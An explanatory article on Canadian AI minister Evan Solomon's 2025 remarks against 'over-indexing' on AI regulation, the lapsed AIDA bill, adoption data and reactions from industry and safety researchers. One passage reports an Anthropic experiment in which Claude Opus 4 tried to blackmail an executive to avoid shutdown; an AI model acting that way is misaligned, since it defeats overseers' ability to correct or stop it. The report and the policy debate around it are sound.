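# Evan Solomon's 2025 remarks on "over-indexing" on AI regulation and the reactions to them

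## What did Evan Solomon say about AI regulation in June 2025?

On 10 June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, told a conference in Ottawa that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and put the economic benefits of AI first. To over-index, in business jargon, is to give one factor too much weight. This was Solomon's first speech as minister, four weeks after he became the first person to hold the job. A year later the law professor Michael Geist (2026) still treated the remark as the starting point of federal AI policy, and judged that the outlook behind it had hardly changed.

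No recording or transcript of the speech appears to be public, so its wording comes from press reports. Anja Karadeglija covered it for the Canadian Press, in a story that ran on the website of the Saskatoon radio station CKOM. Hemmadi (2025) covered it for the business news site The Logic in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*. BetaKit, a site that follows Canadian start-ups, reported it in *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. The three accounts agree on the main phrases but cut the quotations differently, and in one place the cut changes the meaning.

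Solomon spoke at an event hosted by the think tank Canada 2020, almost certainly its summit that day on large national projects. Canada 2020's announcement, *From Ambition to Action* (2025), lists "regulatory delays" and "risk aversion" among the country's troubles. Torys' *From Ambition to Action* (2025), a notice from a law firm with a speaker at the summit, gives the venue as the Château Laurier hotel and the title of one panel as "Speeding Up Project Permitting – From 10 Years to 2". An audience interested in these topics was unlikely to object to a minister complaining of too much regulation.

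### The post and the bill he inherited

Prime Minister Mark Carney created the ministerial post in May 2025 and gave it to Solomon, a journalist and first-term member of Parliament. The ministry sits under the federal innovation department, and Carney sent all his ministers the same general mandate letter. A year later, Senator Denise Batters complained to Solomon about this, saying the letter mentioned AI twice, once to call for "deploying AI at scale" inside government (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because Solomon had no mandate letter of his own, his June speeches were the closest thing the public had to a statement of his role.

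In *I was such a nerd*, an undated Toronto Life interview from early in his tenure, Solomon said the former government may have been "too focused on drafting the perfect regulatory structure" when no such thing exists. He added that regulation was still coming: "There's just no life jacket yet."

The structure he meant was presumably the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which Justin Trudeau's government introduced in June 2022. AIDA was one of three proposed acts in Bill C-27. The other two dealt with private-sector privacy and a tribunal to help enforce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-27 summary*.

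AIDA would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems in commercial use. The bill left the definition of high impact to later regulations, but officials explained their thinking in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022). They would look at how severe the possible harm was, how many people a system touched, whether those people could realistically opt out, and whether another law already covered the risk. They also named four kinds of system that interested them:

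- software that screens people for jobs or for services such as credit
- biometric systems that identify people or infer things about them
- systems that can influence behaviour on a large scale, such as content recommendation
- systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving vehicles and hospital triage

A business responsible for such a system would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output before making it available. It would also have had to design the system so that the people running it could oversee it, and give the public enough information to understand what it could and could not do. "Biased output" meant an unjustified, adverse difference in treatment on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, including through proxies. For example, a lender's system could consider income but could not use it as a stand-in for race or gender.

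A new AI and Data Commissioner would have helped the minister enforce these rules, with power to order outside audits. The act would also have criminalized certain conduct, including reckless deployment that causes serious harm. Officials expected the first regulations to take effect two years after the bill became law. They allowed six months for initial consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the drafts and three more before the regulations took effect.

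C-27 never became law. The House of Commons approved it in principle on 24 April 2023 and sent it to committee. The legislative record, Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), lists 34 committee meetings on the bill over the following year and a half, the last in September 2024. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every bill still before it. The law firm Blakes (2025) explained at the time that to revive a bill, a government has to reintroduce it and take it through three readings in each chamber.

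In June 2025 Canada had no AI statute to loosen. If the previous government had over-indexed on regulation, it had done so through a bill that never took effect, its public statements and a treaty. BetaKit noted that Trudeau emphasised guardrails and transparency before leaving office, and under him Canada signed the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The same government had also committed $2 billion to computing power for AI. In Solomon's defence, a pending law can burden businesses before it passes, and the officials behind AIDA acknowledged that researchers and companies worried about the uncertainty. Still, "over-indexing" described the government's attention more than any burden on Canadian firms at the time.

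Other governments had been moving in the same direction. The first global summit on AI safety took place in Britain in 2023, when experts were warning of dangers including a threat to human existence. At a follow-up in Korea in 2024, countries agreed to launch a network of publicly funded safety institutes. The organisers of the third meeting, in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and broadened the agenda, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech there to push back on European efforts to regulate AI. In Washington, President Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill included a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Canadian Press story on CKOM describes Solomon's speech as part of this shift, and he said as much when he spoke of re-examining the old bill in a "new environment".

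### The speech of 10 June

Solomon gave his ministry four priorities: scaling up the Canadian AI industry, driving adoption of AI by businesses and public bodies, making sure Canadians trust the technology, and securing Canadian sovereignty over it. Three days later, the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes a successful visit to VivaTech 2025 in Paris* (2025) quoted him describing these priorities more fully. He said adoption was meant to "spur economic growth", trust meant trust in "the responsible use of AI", and sovereignty meant "sovereign data centres and secure cloud".

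That list does not include regulation, which would fit under trust, if anywhere. By Solomon's account, much of the reason for wanting trust was that Canadians would not adopt AI without it.

Judging by the reports, most of the speech was about money and customers. Solomon said the government would have to "invest billions of dollars". He said it would support firms such as Cohere, a Toronto generative AI company, and described this as using government as industrial policy "to champion our champions". Hemmadi reported that he argued that a federal contract validates a start-up in the eyes of foreign investors, and that higher defence spending would help firms whose products have both military and civilian uses. Solomon also said the tax agency could use chatbots to answer callers faster. For small and medium-sized businesses, which he said lagged behind large ones, he mentioned tax credits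 and flow-through shares, which in Canada let a company pass certain deductions on to its investors. He said AI adoption could bring a gain of up to eight percent of GDP.

Solomon said the job of regulation was not to find "a saddle to throw on the bucking bronco called AI innovation", because "That's hard", but "to make sure that the horse doesn't kick people in the face". He then turned immediately to people's data and privacy. Taken at face value, his comment implies that the state should prevent injuries from AI but not steer the technology. AIDA was also mainly about preventing injuries, but it would have required companies to look for possible harms before releasing a system. Solomon did not say, in any of the reports, whether he considered that kind of advance check a saddle.

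Solomon said his regulatory focus would be data protection and privacy, with further regulation to follow in steps. In effect, he was still considering the privacy half of C-27 but had set the other half aside. The old bill's privacy act would have let people have their personal information deleted, given children's data stronger protection, and allowed fines of up to five percent of a company's global revenue or $25 million, whichever was greater. These powers would cover AI that uses personal information, including much of its use in hiring, lending and biometric identification. They would do much less about a self-driving car that misjudges a crossing, or a triage system that fails patients while handling their records lawfully. Starting with privacy leaves such risks to existing law until a later step, for which Solomon gave no date.

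The first of his two reasons for holding back was competition between states. He said constraints on AI had not worked internationally, that there were "lots of leakages", and that the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation". This was roughly true of the White House in mid-2025, but it overlooked much of what was happening elsewhere. The European Union had an AI Act, Canada had just signed a binding treaty, and American states were interested enough in writing AI laws that some in Washington wanted a ten-year ban on them. The refusal of two large powers to accept a common rule is a reason to doubt a global agreement, but it does not settle whether Canada should require a bank to test its lending software on Canadians.

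The second reason was that acting alone would be a "waste of time", though the reports differ on what that covered. The Canadian Press applied the phrase to Canada going it alone. BetaKit printed a longer quotation, in which Solomon said the government would not go into "a little black box", consult 5,000 people, study best practice around the world, "come up with the Canadian regulatory solution", and then go it alone. In that version, he was also dismissing the consultation and the study, and Hemmadi likewise reported that Ottawa would not launch a new large-scale consultation. Critics who heard a minister dismissing public input were working from the longer quotation, while the shorter one gives them little to object to.

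AIDA's drafters wrote that they had drawn on the approaches of the European Union, Britain and the United States. They took their definition of an AI system from work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and wanted Canadian rules to be compatible with the EU's, so it is inaccurate to describe the bill as an attempt to design something uniquely Canadian. Solomon was repeating a real complaint, since multinational technology companies did claim that the bill was out of step with other major markets, but they were objecting to the result rather than to the drafters' aims.

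Solomon also made more even-handed remarks in the speech, which got less attention. He said the government would not "abandon regulation". He said that technical ingenuity and what he called social ingenuity, meaning laws and rules, had to go together, and that "the balance is incredibly tricky". He worried that rules that constrained innovation could bring a "terrible productivity loss". He closed by describing a new "Gutenberg moment" and said the fight for Canada was to shape and lead change, "not to scare people". That phrase recalls the first half of his famous remark, in which he complained of warnings as well as regulation. At the time, some of the best-known people issuing warnings about AI were Canadian scientists.

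### Paris and Toronto

Later that week Solomon was in Paris for VivaTech, Europe's largest technology fair, where Canada was country of the year. The visit was mostly trade promotion. He met ministers from France, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates and an Nvidia executive, and joined the Montreal company Hypertec as it announced a $5 billion plan for data centres in four European countries. The official release on the trip mentions mitigating AI's risks but never contains the word "regulation".

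On stage in Paris with the head of Scale AI (a federally funded Canadian innovation cluster, unrelated to the American data company of the same name), Solomon described his fears. One was that other states would "leapfrog ahead of us", and his biggest was "that everyone tries to do something alone". He also said he feared "unconstrained development without any ethics and values", which suggests he still worried about the technology. He had just argued in Ottawa that the countries best placed to constrain AI would refuse to, but in Paris he did not explain what would constrain it instead.

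On 24 June, during Toronto Tech Week, Solomon spoke at a private lunch for chief executives at Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme. He gave an interview afterwards, which BetaKit published as *“Light, tight, right” regulation*. (The date follows from a Government of Canada (2025) release, which puts his visit to the MaRS innovation centre, the day after the lunch, on 25 June.) He told the executives that "We shouldn't abandon risk mitigation", but that the government also had to avoid stifling innovators. In the interview, he said Canada needed rules that were "light, tight, [and] right". The framework would cover how copyright applies to AI, but he wanted the courts to finish with the pending cases first because they would indicate what compensation the market would bear.

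He was also clearer about the old legislation. On 10 June he had said that C-27 was "not gone" and that the government would have to "re-examine" it. Two weeks later he told BetaKit that the government did not plan to revive AIDA but was considering which parts to carry forward. "We are not going to just repeat what happened," he said.

The two statements are compatible, although the second reversed the tone of the first. C-27 had been dead since January, so "not gone" could only have meant that its contents might return. The bill comprised three acts, one of which was AIDA, so a minister who intended to bring back the privacy part and drop the AI part but salvage pieces of it could truthfully have said both things. Hemmadi already had the impression after the first speech that Solomon was in no hurry to revive the AI law.

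By the end of June, Solomon had ruled out bringing back AIDA as it stood, writing rules unique to Canada, and opening a large new consultation. He still left room for regulating AI: he had promised privacy rules, said that copyright rules would follow, and left open which of AIDA's duties might survive. The reports of his June appearances contain no commitment for or against regulating frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time and the subject of most of the warnings.

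The phrase "light, tight, right" clarified little, because Solomon did not say in June which rules would be light and which tight, and listeners interpreted it for themselves. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who advises on AI, later told a parliamentary committee that she had understood it to mean regulation "in a tailored and focused manner", much like that of Britain and Singapore (the exchange is on openparliament.ca). Luc Thériault, the Bloc Québécois member questioning her, thought the government was ranking economic advantage above regulation, and asked whether the two did not deserve equal weight.

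Solomon later recalled the pushback at an Ottawa breakfast for LGBTQ people in technology and business. He complained that "The first thing people seize on is 'light,'" as if the government did not intend to protect anyone. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI regulation will be “airtight” on bias, racism, and hate*, which reported the remarks, almost certainly dates from the first half of 2026, since it describes the national AI strategy as having missed its end-of-2025 deadline and the government published that strategy on 4 June 2026. Solomon now specified that rules would be light where innovation needed room and "airtight" on bias, racism and hate. He also said the government was looking closely at algorithmic transparency as a way to find out whether a system was biased against marginalised groups. Checking commercial AI for that kind of bias had been one of the central duties in AIDA.

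## How did industry respond, and was the economic argument sound?

Canadian technology companies mostly welcomed Solomon's remarks. Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, liked Solomon's approach but told BetaKit that promoting adoption was not enough. He agreed that firms become more productive by using AI, but saw larger gains in having Canadian companies sell it. "We need to ensure that Canadians own this technology," he said. Firms can adopt AI quickly by buying American software, so Solomon could meet his adoption goal without achieving the Canadian ownership Bergen wanted.

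Adithya Rao, an investment director at Scale AI, called the shift from regulation to adoption "exactly what Canada's AI ecosystem needed" in a LinkedIn post about the speech. He also praised the plan to use government contracts to validate start-ups. Scale AI depends on federal funding, so his post is weak evidence of what independent companies thought.

Mike Murchison, an executive who stood to gain from Solomon's plans, wanted both AI adoption and AI legislation. He runs Ada, a Canadian company that sells AI customer-service software, and Solomon had named Ada in the speech as an example of how to shorten waits at government call centres. Murchison set out his views in a memo for Build Canada, a pro-business policy platform, though BetaKit does not present the memo as a reply to the speech. He blamed risk aversion in government and business for Canada's lag. He also wanted Ottawa to reintroduce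 Bill C-27, with provisions to promote access to AI as well as regulate risk, and to set stricter transparency requirements for government AI systems.

According to the IJF, a Canadian investigative news outlet, five organisations reported meeting Solomon in his first month: Google Canada, Bell Canada, Cohere, the quantum computing company Photonic and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. All five wanted a say in AI policy. The list includes no civil society groups, but it covers only reported meetings and Solomon may have held others. Business had also dominated consultations on C-27 under the previous government. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science, found from public records that officials had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups.

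Solomon's economic argument is that Canada adopts AI slowly, adoption raises productivity, and heavy rules slow adoption. Concern about Canada's productivity long predates AI. Output per hour worked grew by about 3 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s but by only 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *From Hype to Output*. Output per hour fell between mid-2020 and mid-2023 and has since grown by less than 1 percent a year.

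### How slowly Canada adopts AI

Six days after the speech, Statistics Canada reported that 12.2 percent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year, up from 6.1 percent a year earlier. Hemmadi (2025), in *Canadian business use of AI doubled over last year*, added that Canadian firms are "notoriously slow" to take up digital tools. By spring 2026 the share had reached 19.2 percent, ranging from 42.3 percent in information and cultural industries to 4.5 percent in farming, forestry and fishing, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). In the agency's next survey, in July and August 2026, about a quarter of businesses planned to use AI within a year, up from 14.5 percent the year before, as HRD Canada's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* (2026) reported.

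These numbers are low but rising fast. Whether Canada is behind other countries is harder to judge, because adoption rates depend on what a survey asks. Chawla and Arnburg (2026), in *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, note that Canadian estimates run from about 15 percent to over 90 percent. In their own sample of 314 firms, 58 percent used AI in their operations, with 8 percent making significant use of it, 21 percent moderate use, and 29 percent infrequent or experimental use. They cite recent research in which about 70 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used some form of AI, but also American and British surveys with single-digit rates. Solomon was right that few Canadian businesses relied on AI, and probably right that Canada trailed some of its peers, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

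### What adoption is worth

The reports of the speech give no source for Solomon's claim that AI adoption could add up to eight percent to GDP. BetaKit compared it with an estimate the consultancy Accenture produced with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Empowering the Future*, generative AI could save Canadian workers up to 125 hours a year, raise productivity by 8 percent and add $187 billion a year to the economy by 2030.

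If this was Solomon's source, he changed its meaning. In BNN Bloomberg's *Generative AI could add $187 billion to Canada's economy by 2030* (2024), the eight percent refers to labour productivity. GDP would rise by the same percentage only if people worked as many hours as before, and by less if employers used the saved time to cut jobs or hours. The forecast also assumes an adoption rate of 40 percent, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Generative AI to boost Canadian economy by $187bn*, which is about twice the share of businesses that Statistics Canada counted as using AI in 2026. Microsoft also sells the products whose value it was estimating.

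Other forecasters disagree on the amount. The Conference Board of Canada's *Canada’s AI Economy* (2025) gives nearly the same figure for generative AI, $185 billion a year by 2030. It also projects that AI could raise labour productivity by 17.1 percent over 20 years. That averages about 0.8 percent a year, which would roughly double Canada's recent growth rate but is much slower than Solomon's figure might suggest. Scale AI, the cluster whose investment director had cheered the speech, published a far smaller estimate than Microsoft's. Deloitte, which prepared it, put the gains at up to $78 billion across 13 sectors by 2030, according to Lowey's *Widespread adoption of AI could significantly boost Canada’s GDP and productivity* (2025).

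All of these are projections. For measured effects, BetaKit pointed to a study of 7,000 Danish workplaces, which it described as finding limited productivity gains from chatbots. The study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to official employment records. The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), compares people who took up chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the tools arrived. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, it found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

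This is weaker evidence against Solomon than BetaKit's summary implies. Humlum and Vestergaard measured pay and hours, because they had company financial data only up to 2022. Their results would miss a firm whose staff produce more for the same wages. Many workers reported benefits. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and trained people, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users put the saved time into other tasks. The records also end in December 2024, so they cover none of the much more capable systems released since. The study is a good reason to doubt that large gains appear quickly in workers' pay, but it does not measure how much AI adds to output.

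Recent Canadian evidence is lukewarm too. On 2 December 2026, Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’* reported on a Deloitte survey in which 23 percent of businesses using AI said their costs had fallen. Lower costs are only one kind of benefit, and firms may take years to reorganise around a new technology. But eighteen months after the speech, an eight percent gain was still a forecast.

### Whether rules hold firms back

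Regulation matters to this argument only if it is what stops firms from using AI. Statistics Canada has asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the coming year for their reasons, and they could give more than one. The main answers, from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025), were these:

| Reason for not planning to use AI | July–August 2024 | July–August 2025 |
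|---|---|---|
| Not relevant to the firm's goods or services | 74.2% | 78.1% |
| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Privacy or security concerns | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Technology not mature enough | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Too expensive | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Concerns about bias | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Laws and regulations prevent or restrict use | 1.4% | 2.2% |

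In the summer of 2024, when AIDA was before a Commons committee, 1.4 percent of firms that had not adopted AI blamed laws or regulations. A year later, after the bill had died, the figure was slightly higher. Investment Executive's *Businesses cheery ahead of trade spat* reported that in the summer of 2026 the leading reasons for not adopting AI were still lack of relevance (79.1 percent), privacy and security (10.8 percent) and lack of knowledge (9.9 percent). Chawla and Arnburg also found that most non-adopters said AI was not useful to them, and that regulatory obstacles ranked near the bottom of their reasons. Friesen (2026), in *StatCan's first AI workforce survey*, similarly reported that 56 percent of workers who did not use generative AI said it did not apply to their jobs.

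The adoption figures also fit badly with the idea that AIDA was holding firms back, because adoption did not jump when the bill died. Business use of AI rose by 6.1 percentage points in the year to spring 2025, for most of which the bill was pending, and by 7 points in the following year. The comparison is rough because AI improved a great deal over those two years.

Businesses in some industries do worry about regulation. According to Statistics Canada, 21.9 percent of businesses in information and cultural industries named regulatory concerns as a barrier in spring 2026, as did 17.6 percent in health care and social assistance. Information and cultural businesses also use AI the most, so perhaps firms run into regulatory questions only once they start using it seriously.

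This evidence doesn't show what a heavy AI law would do, since Canada has never had one. A contractor who sees no use for AI has no reason to think about compliance. But the surveys show that regulation was not the main cause of slow adoption in 2025, and that dropping a draft law would not persuade many of the firms that weren't using AI to adopt it.

A better case for restraint concerns where AI companies choose to operate. Michael Geist made it in *Solomon's Choice* in May 2025, before Solomon's speech. He wrote that the Trudeau government had used the EU's AI Act as its "north star" just as other countries were turning away from the European approach. Under Trump, the United States was replacing restrictive rules with flexible guidelines. Canada risked losing companies and capital to the United States if it followed Europe, but following the American approach could expose it to real harms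 from AI "without an effective regulatory response". Geist thought Solomon would have to pick a side. He was also sceptical of the spending that Solomon would soon promise, since federal money would never be more than "a rounding error" in worldwide AI investment.

Geist did not estimate how many companies might leave. His argument applies mainly to firms that build AI and can move. A hospital or a credit union in Saskatchewan will not relocate to avoid an audit, and a law could treat developers and users differently.

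### Rules as a source of trust

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, rejected the idea that a country has to choose between regulation and growth. Her op-ed in the Hill Times, an Ottawa political newspaper, on 2 July 2025 was about Carney's economic plans in general and did not mention Solomon's speech. She argued that regulation lets diners assume a restaurant's food is safe without inspecting the kitchen, and that businesses need the same assurance before they will buy AI.

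She agreed with Solomon about part of the problem. Governments "cannot afford to overregulate AI", she wrote, and piling up processes and impact assessments can raise costs without making anyone safer. AIDA, with its duties to assess and document risk, was open to that criticism. Her alternative, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is a "regulatory market". It would work like this:

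1. The government decides how much risk is acceptable. It might, for example, set a limit on how often a hospital's triage system may miss an urgent case.
2. It licenses private companies to act as regulators and supervises them.
3. A business that builds or uses AI hires one of these companies to make sure its systems stay within the limit. The private regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ways of testing.
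4. In return, the business gets a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for those who meet set conditions. Insurance against AI failures would encourage adoption further.

Hadfield's example of the kind of company she meant was Armilla AI, a Toronto start-up that sells AI insurance together with risk assessments.

But businesses would choose and pay their own regulators, and might prefer lenient ones. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield relies on government licensing and oversight to prevent this, so the state would still need people who can tell a good test from a bad one. It would also need a law to create the licences and safe harbours, which is more than Solomon offered in June.

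Hadfield supported her claim about trust with analogies, but some Canadian data is relevant to it. Statistics Canada found that cybersecurity and privacy concerns were the most common barrier to AI use in spring 2026, affecting 13.4 percent of all businesses and 30 percent of those with at least 100 employees. Clear rules with real penalties might reassure some of these firms, but they would do less for those mainly worried about hackers.

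BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* reported that two officials defended regulation at an October 2025 technology governance conference in Montreal, where Solomon also spoke. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said that rules make innovation possible and that "accountability comes alive through rules." Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, said regulation was not a "zero-sum game" and that a country could have both strong privacy protection and a strong economy. He asked for stronger enforcement, which he called "low-hanging fruit". McGrath was defending his own institution's laws, and Dufresne was asking for powers his office would use. But Dufresne's request was compatible with Solomon's plan to start with privacy, and the surveys suggest that, of any new rules, those on privacy have the best chance of helping adoption.

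### The dispute over "doom and gloom"

Some people in the industry shared Solomon's impatience with warnings about AI. Late in 2025, they complained openly about Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two Canadian pioneers of modern AI who warn that it could be catastrophic. Patriquin (2025) collected these complaints in a column for The Logic, *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*.

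Nicole Janssen, co-founder of the Edmonton AI consultancy AltaML, sat with Bengio on the federal government's AI advisory council. She said scaremongering had left Canadians knowing too little about AI, and that this had reduced adoption. Bergen, who was about to leave the Council of Canadian Innovators, said people without optimism about the future "shouldn't be working in technology and innovation". Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, valued the two scientists' work but thought they took up so much attention that others should lead on other aspects of innovation.

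Janssen may be right that ignorance slows adoption. About a tenth of the firms with no plans for AI say they do not know what it can do, and some of those that call it irrelevant are probably mistaken. There is much less evidence that Bengio and Hinton caused this ignorance. Patriquin cited a KPMG survey that ranked Canada behind all but a handful of countries in AI training and literacy, but he allowed that this might be a coincidence. Bengio and Hinton's warnings reached the whole world, so they do not easily explain why Canada in particular would fall behind. Canadians also heard the opposite view from Richard Sutton, a scientist of similar standing and chief scientific advisor of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, who said in May 2025 that fear was behind calls to pause AI development or impose safety requirements (Hemmadi, 2025, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control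 of AI’*).

Bengio told Patriquin that scientists have a duty to warn the public and policymakers of significant risks and to help find solutions, and that this duty matters more as AI becomes more powerful. He answered the economic complaint by saying that safety in advanced AI is "fundamentally synonymous with both trustworthiness and reliability", and that the industry could not keep growing without them. Solomon had also linked trust to adoption in June.

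## What did AI safety researchers and civil society groups object to?

AI safety researchers worried mainly about where the technology was heading, including towards systems that people cannot control. Civil society groups cared more about the harm AI was already doing and about whose advice Solomon was taking. Most of these critics wanted more regulation than he had offered in June 2025. His argument that Canada should not act alone addresses the researchers' concerns much better than those of the civil society groups.

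### The safety researchers

The most direct reply to the speech from the AI safety community came from Ankesh Chandaria, chief executive of the AI Safety Foundation. In the magazine Policy Options, he called Solomon's four priorities "a solid foundation" but objected that Solomon's idea of trust hardly went beyond privacy and data. He wanted it to cover how AI systems work, whether they treat people fairly and how the public holds their makers to account.

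He asked for three additions. Committees that included ordinary citizens would decide how much risk was acceptable, and Parliament would have to review high-impact uses of AI. The government would set clear limits on the uses that most need scrutiny, as the EU does for facial recognition and for automated decisions about jobs, credit and policing. It would also support safety research and encourage audits, transparency and "regulatory sandboxes", where developers test systems under official supervision.

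Solomon could have accepted the research without changing his approach, since Canada had launched an AI safety institute in 2024. Parliamentary review would be much harder. Chandaria himself pointed out that AI capabilities develop in months and legislation takes years, and Bill C-27 had died in committee. A duty to review every high-impact system would either overwhelm members of Parliament or become a formality.

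In *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, a profile for The Walrus magazine, Lunau (2026) reports that someone had already asked Solomon a safety question at the Canada 2020 event, about regulating AI that tries to preserve itself. (In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut off.) "How do you regulate? No constraint has worked," Solomon replied, noting that Canada had a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI.

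Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, thinks such codes fail under competition. In the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he gave the example of Anthropic, which he said had just gone back on a pledge to deploy only safe systems because its rivals were pressing ahead.

Two weeks after the speech, Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point about the companies in a debate with Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder who once worked for him at Google. The debate took place the day after Solomon promised "light, tight, [and] right" rules at Toronto Tech Week. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to “regulations with teeth”* reported that Hinton said large technology companies did not want strong regulation and compared them to oil companies. He agreed with Solomon on AI adoption and called Canadian businesses' caution "a big problem".

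Joe Castaldo reported in the Globe and Mail on 26 June that Hinton was due to meet Solomon and would urge him to regulate AI. Neither man seems to have described the meeting in public. Eight months later, a senator asked Hinton whether the government had consulted him on its upcoming AI strategy. Hinton said, "I wasn't really consulted," but blamed himself for being too busy to take the opportunities the government gave him.

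### Whether Canada should act alone

Solomon had argued that going it alone was a "waste of time" because the United States and China would accept no limits on AI. Yoshua Bengio agreed that Canada could achieve little alone. "Canada is too small by itself to have an influence," he said at a conference in Montreal in October 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*. But he concluded that Canada should work with the European Union and other allies to write rules and build safer AI. "We don't just need regulation, we need international treaties," BetaKit quoted him as saying at the same conference.

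Bengio would require developers to disclose what their systems can do, what data they were trained on, what resources they consume, what risks they pose and how the company manages those risks. He thought regulators lacked the expertise to check the most advanced models, so he would also make companies submit to independent auditors or insurers. Hadfield's licensed private regulators would do much the same job.

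Bengio's experience shows how hard it is to get countries to cooperate. He led a scientific report on AI risks intended for dozens of governments, which drew a muted response in January 2025. By October, France, Germany and other European states were trying to soften the EU's AI Act, so some of the allies he was counting on were moving closer to Solomon's position on regulation.

Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, said representatives of other countries and international organisations had told him they wanted Canada to do more (*Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy*, a Canadian Press story in paNOW, 2025). One possible subject was keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. Samson said some of these countries were outside the G7 and hoped a member would start the conversation, but could not say so publicly. He said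 Canada was "a little bit shy" because of Trump and the American technology companies.

This suggests that some countries were waiting for someone else to go first, but the evidence is second-hand and comes from unnamed people. Governments that were afraid to speak might also be afraid to follow another country's lead.

Hinton told senators that mid-sized countries could influence American companies. In February 2026 he proposed that Canada, Europe, South Korea and others require developers to test chatbots rigorously before release and report the results. The tests would check, for example, whether a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves, and how easily a user can trick it into explaining how to make a bomb. Companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere, he argued, so if enough countries insisted, the United States might have to adopt rules as well.

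But companies do sometimes offer different services in different countries. In 2023 Meta blocked news on its platforms in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new federal law. American trade pressure is another problem. BetaKit noted that Carney had dropped a tax on large technology firms to avoid stalling talks with Washington. Both cases support Solomon's position if Canada acts alone, but they are weaker evidence against acting with a bloc that includes the EU. Hinton called himself "a complete amateur at policy", and when a senator asked whether Canada could keep unregulated chatbots out, he said he did not know.

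Tessari L'Allié's testimony partly supports Solomon. In January 2026 he told a Commons committee that his organisation did not "openly call for much new regulation" at home, because AI was changing too fast (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026). He said a law that took five years to pass would be designed for a bear cub but have to deal with a grizzly. He preferred to enforce existing laws and add simple measures, such as banning deepfakes and labelling AI content.

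He was far more ambitious than Solomon on diplomacy. He wanted Canada to lead global talks and draft a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. He reasoned that both countries would lose if anyone built a superintelligence that nobody could control. A month later, after what he called another jump in capabilities, he told the Senate committee that Canada "definitely" needed binding rules on testing before release.

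David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic, was even more doubtful about national action. He fears that AI will replace almost all human work and leave citizens with no bargaining power. "No one can unilaterally do much to slow or soften the blow," he told the senators. He proposed working towards global bodies that could limit the development of AI as capable as people.

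Whether Solomon was right depends on what a rule is meant to do. Canada can set conditions for selling an AI system to a Canadian hospital, as it does for selling drugs and cars, and AIDA would have set conditions of this kind. Canada cannot stop a laboratory in California from building a dangerous system, a problem that Bengio, Duvenaud and Tessari L'Allié all thought needed international agreement.

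Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the senators for similar rules. She wanted developers to evaluate their systems and let outside auditors examine them before release, and hospitals, schools and governments to keep monitoring the systems they use. Canada could require all of this without American or Chinese consent. Chandaria was right that Canada "does not need to wait for global consensus to act" on how people use AI, but his advice is less helpful for the frontier systems that worried Bengio and Hinton.

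### The sprint and the open letter

Civil society's objections were mostly about uses of AI that Canada could regulate by itself. Ron Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to human rights, responded in the Globe and Mail in September 2025 to Solomon's comments. According to Citizen Lab's *Canada’s New Minister of AI Must Not Be Naive to Its Harms* (2025), he wrote that AI needed more regulation and that its efficiency was part of the danger. Manipulating public opinion used to take a lot of time and money, but start-ups now sold it as a service. Deibert thought the minister should reduce such risks "rather than naively championing the tech".

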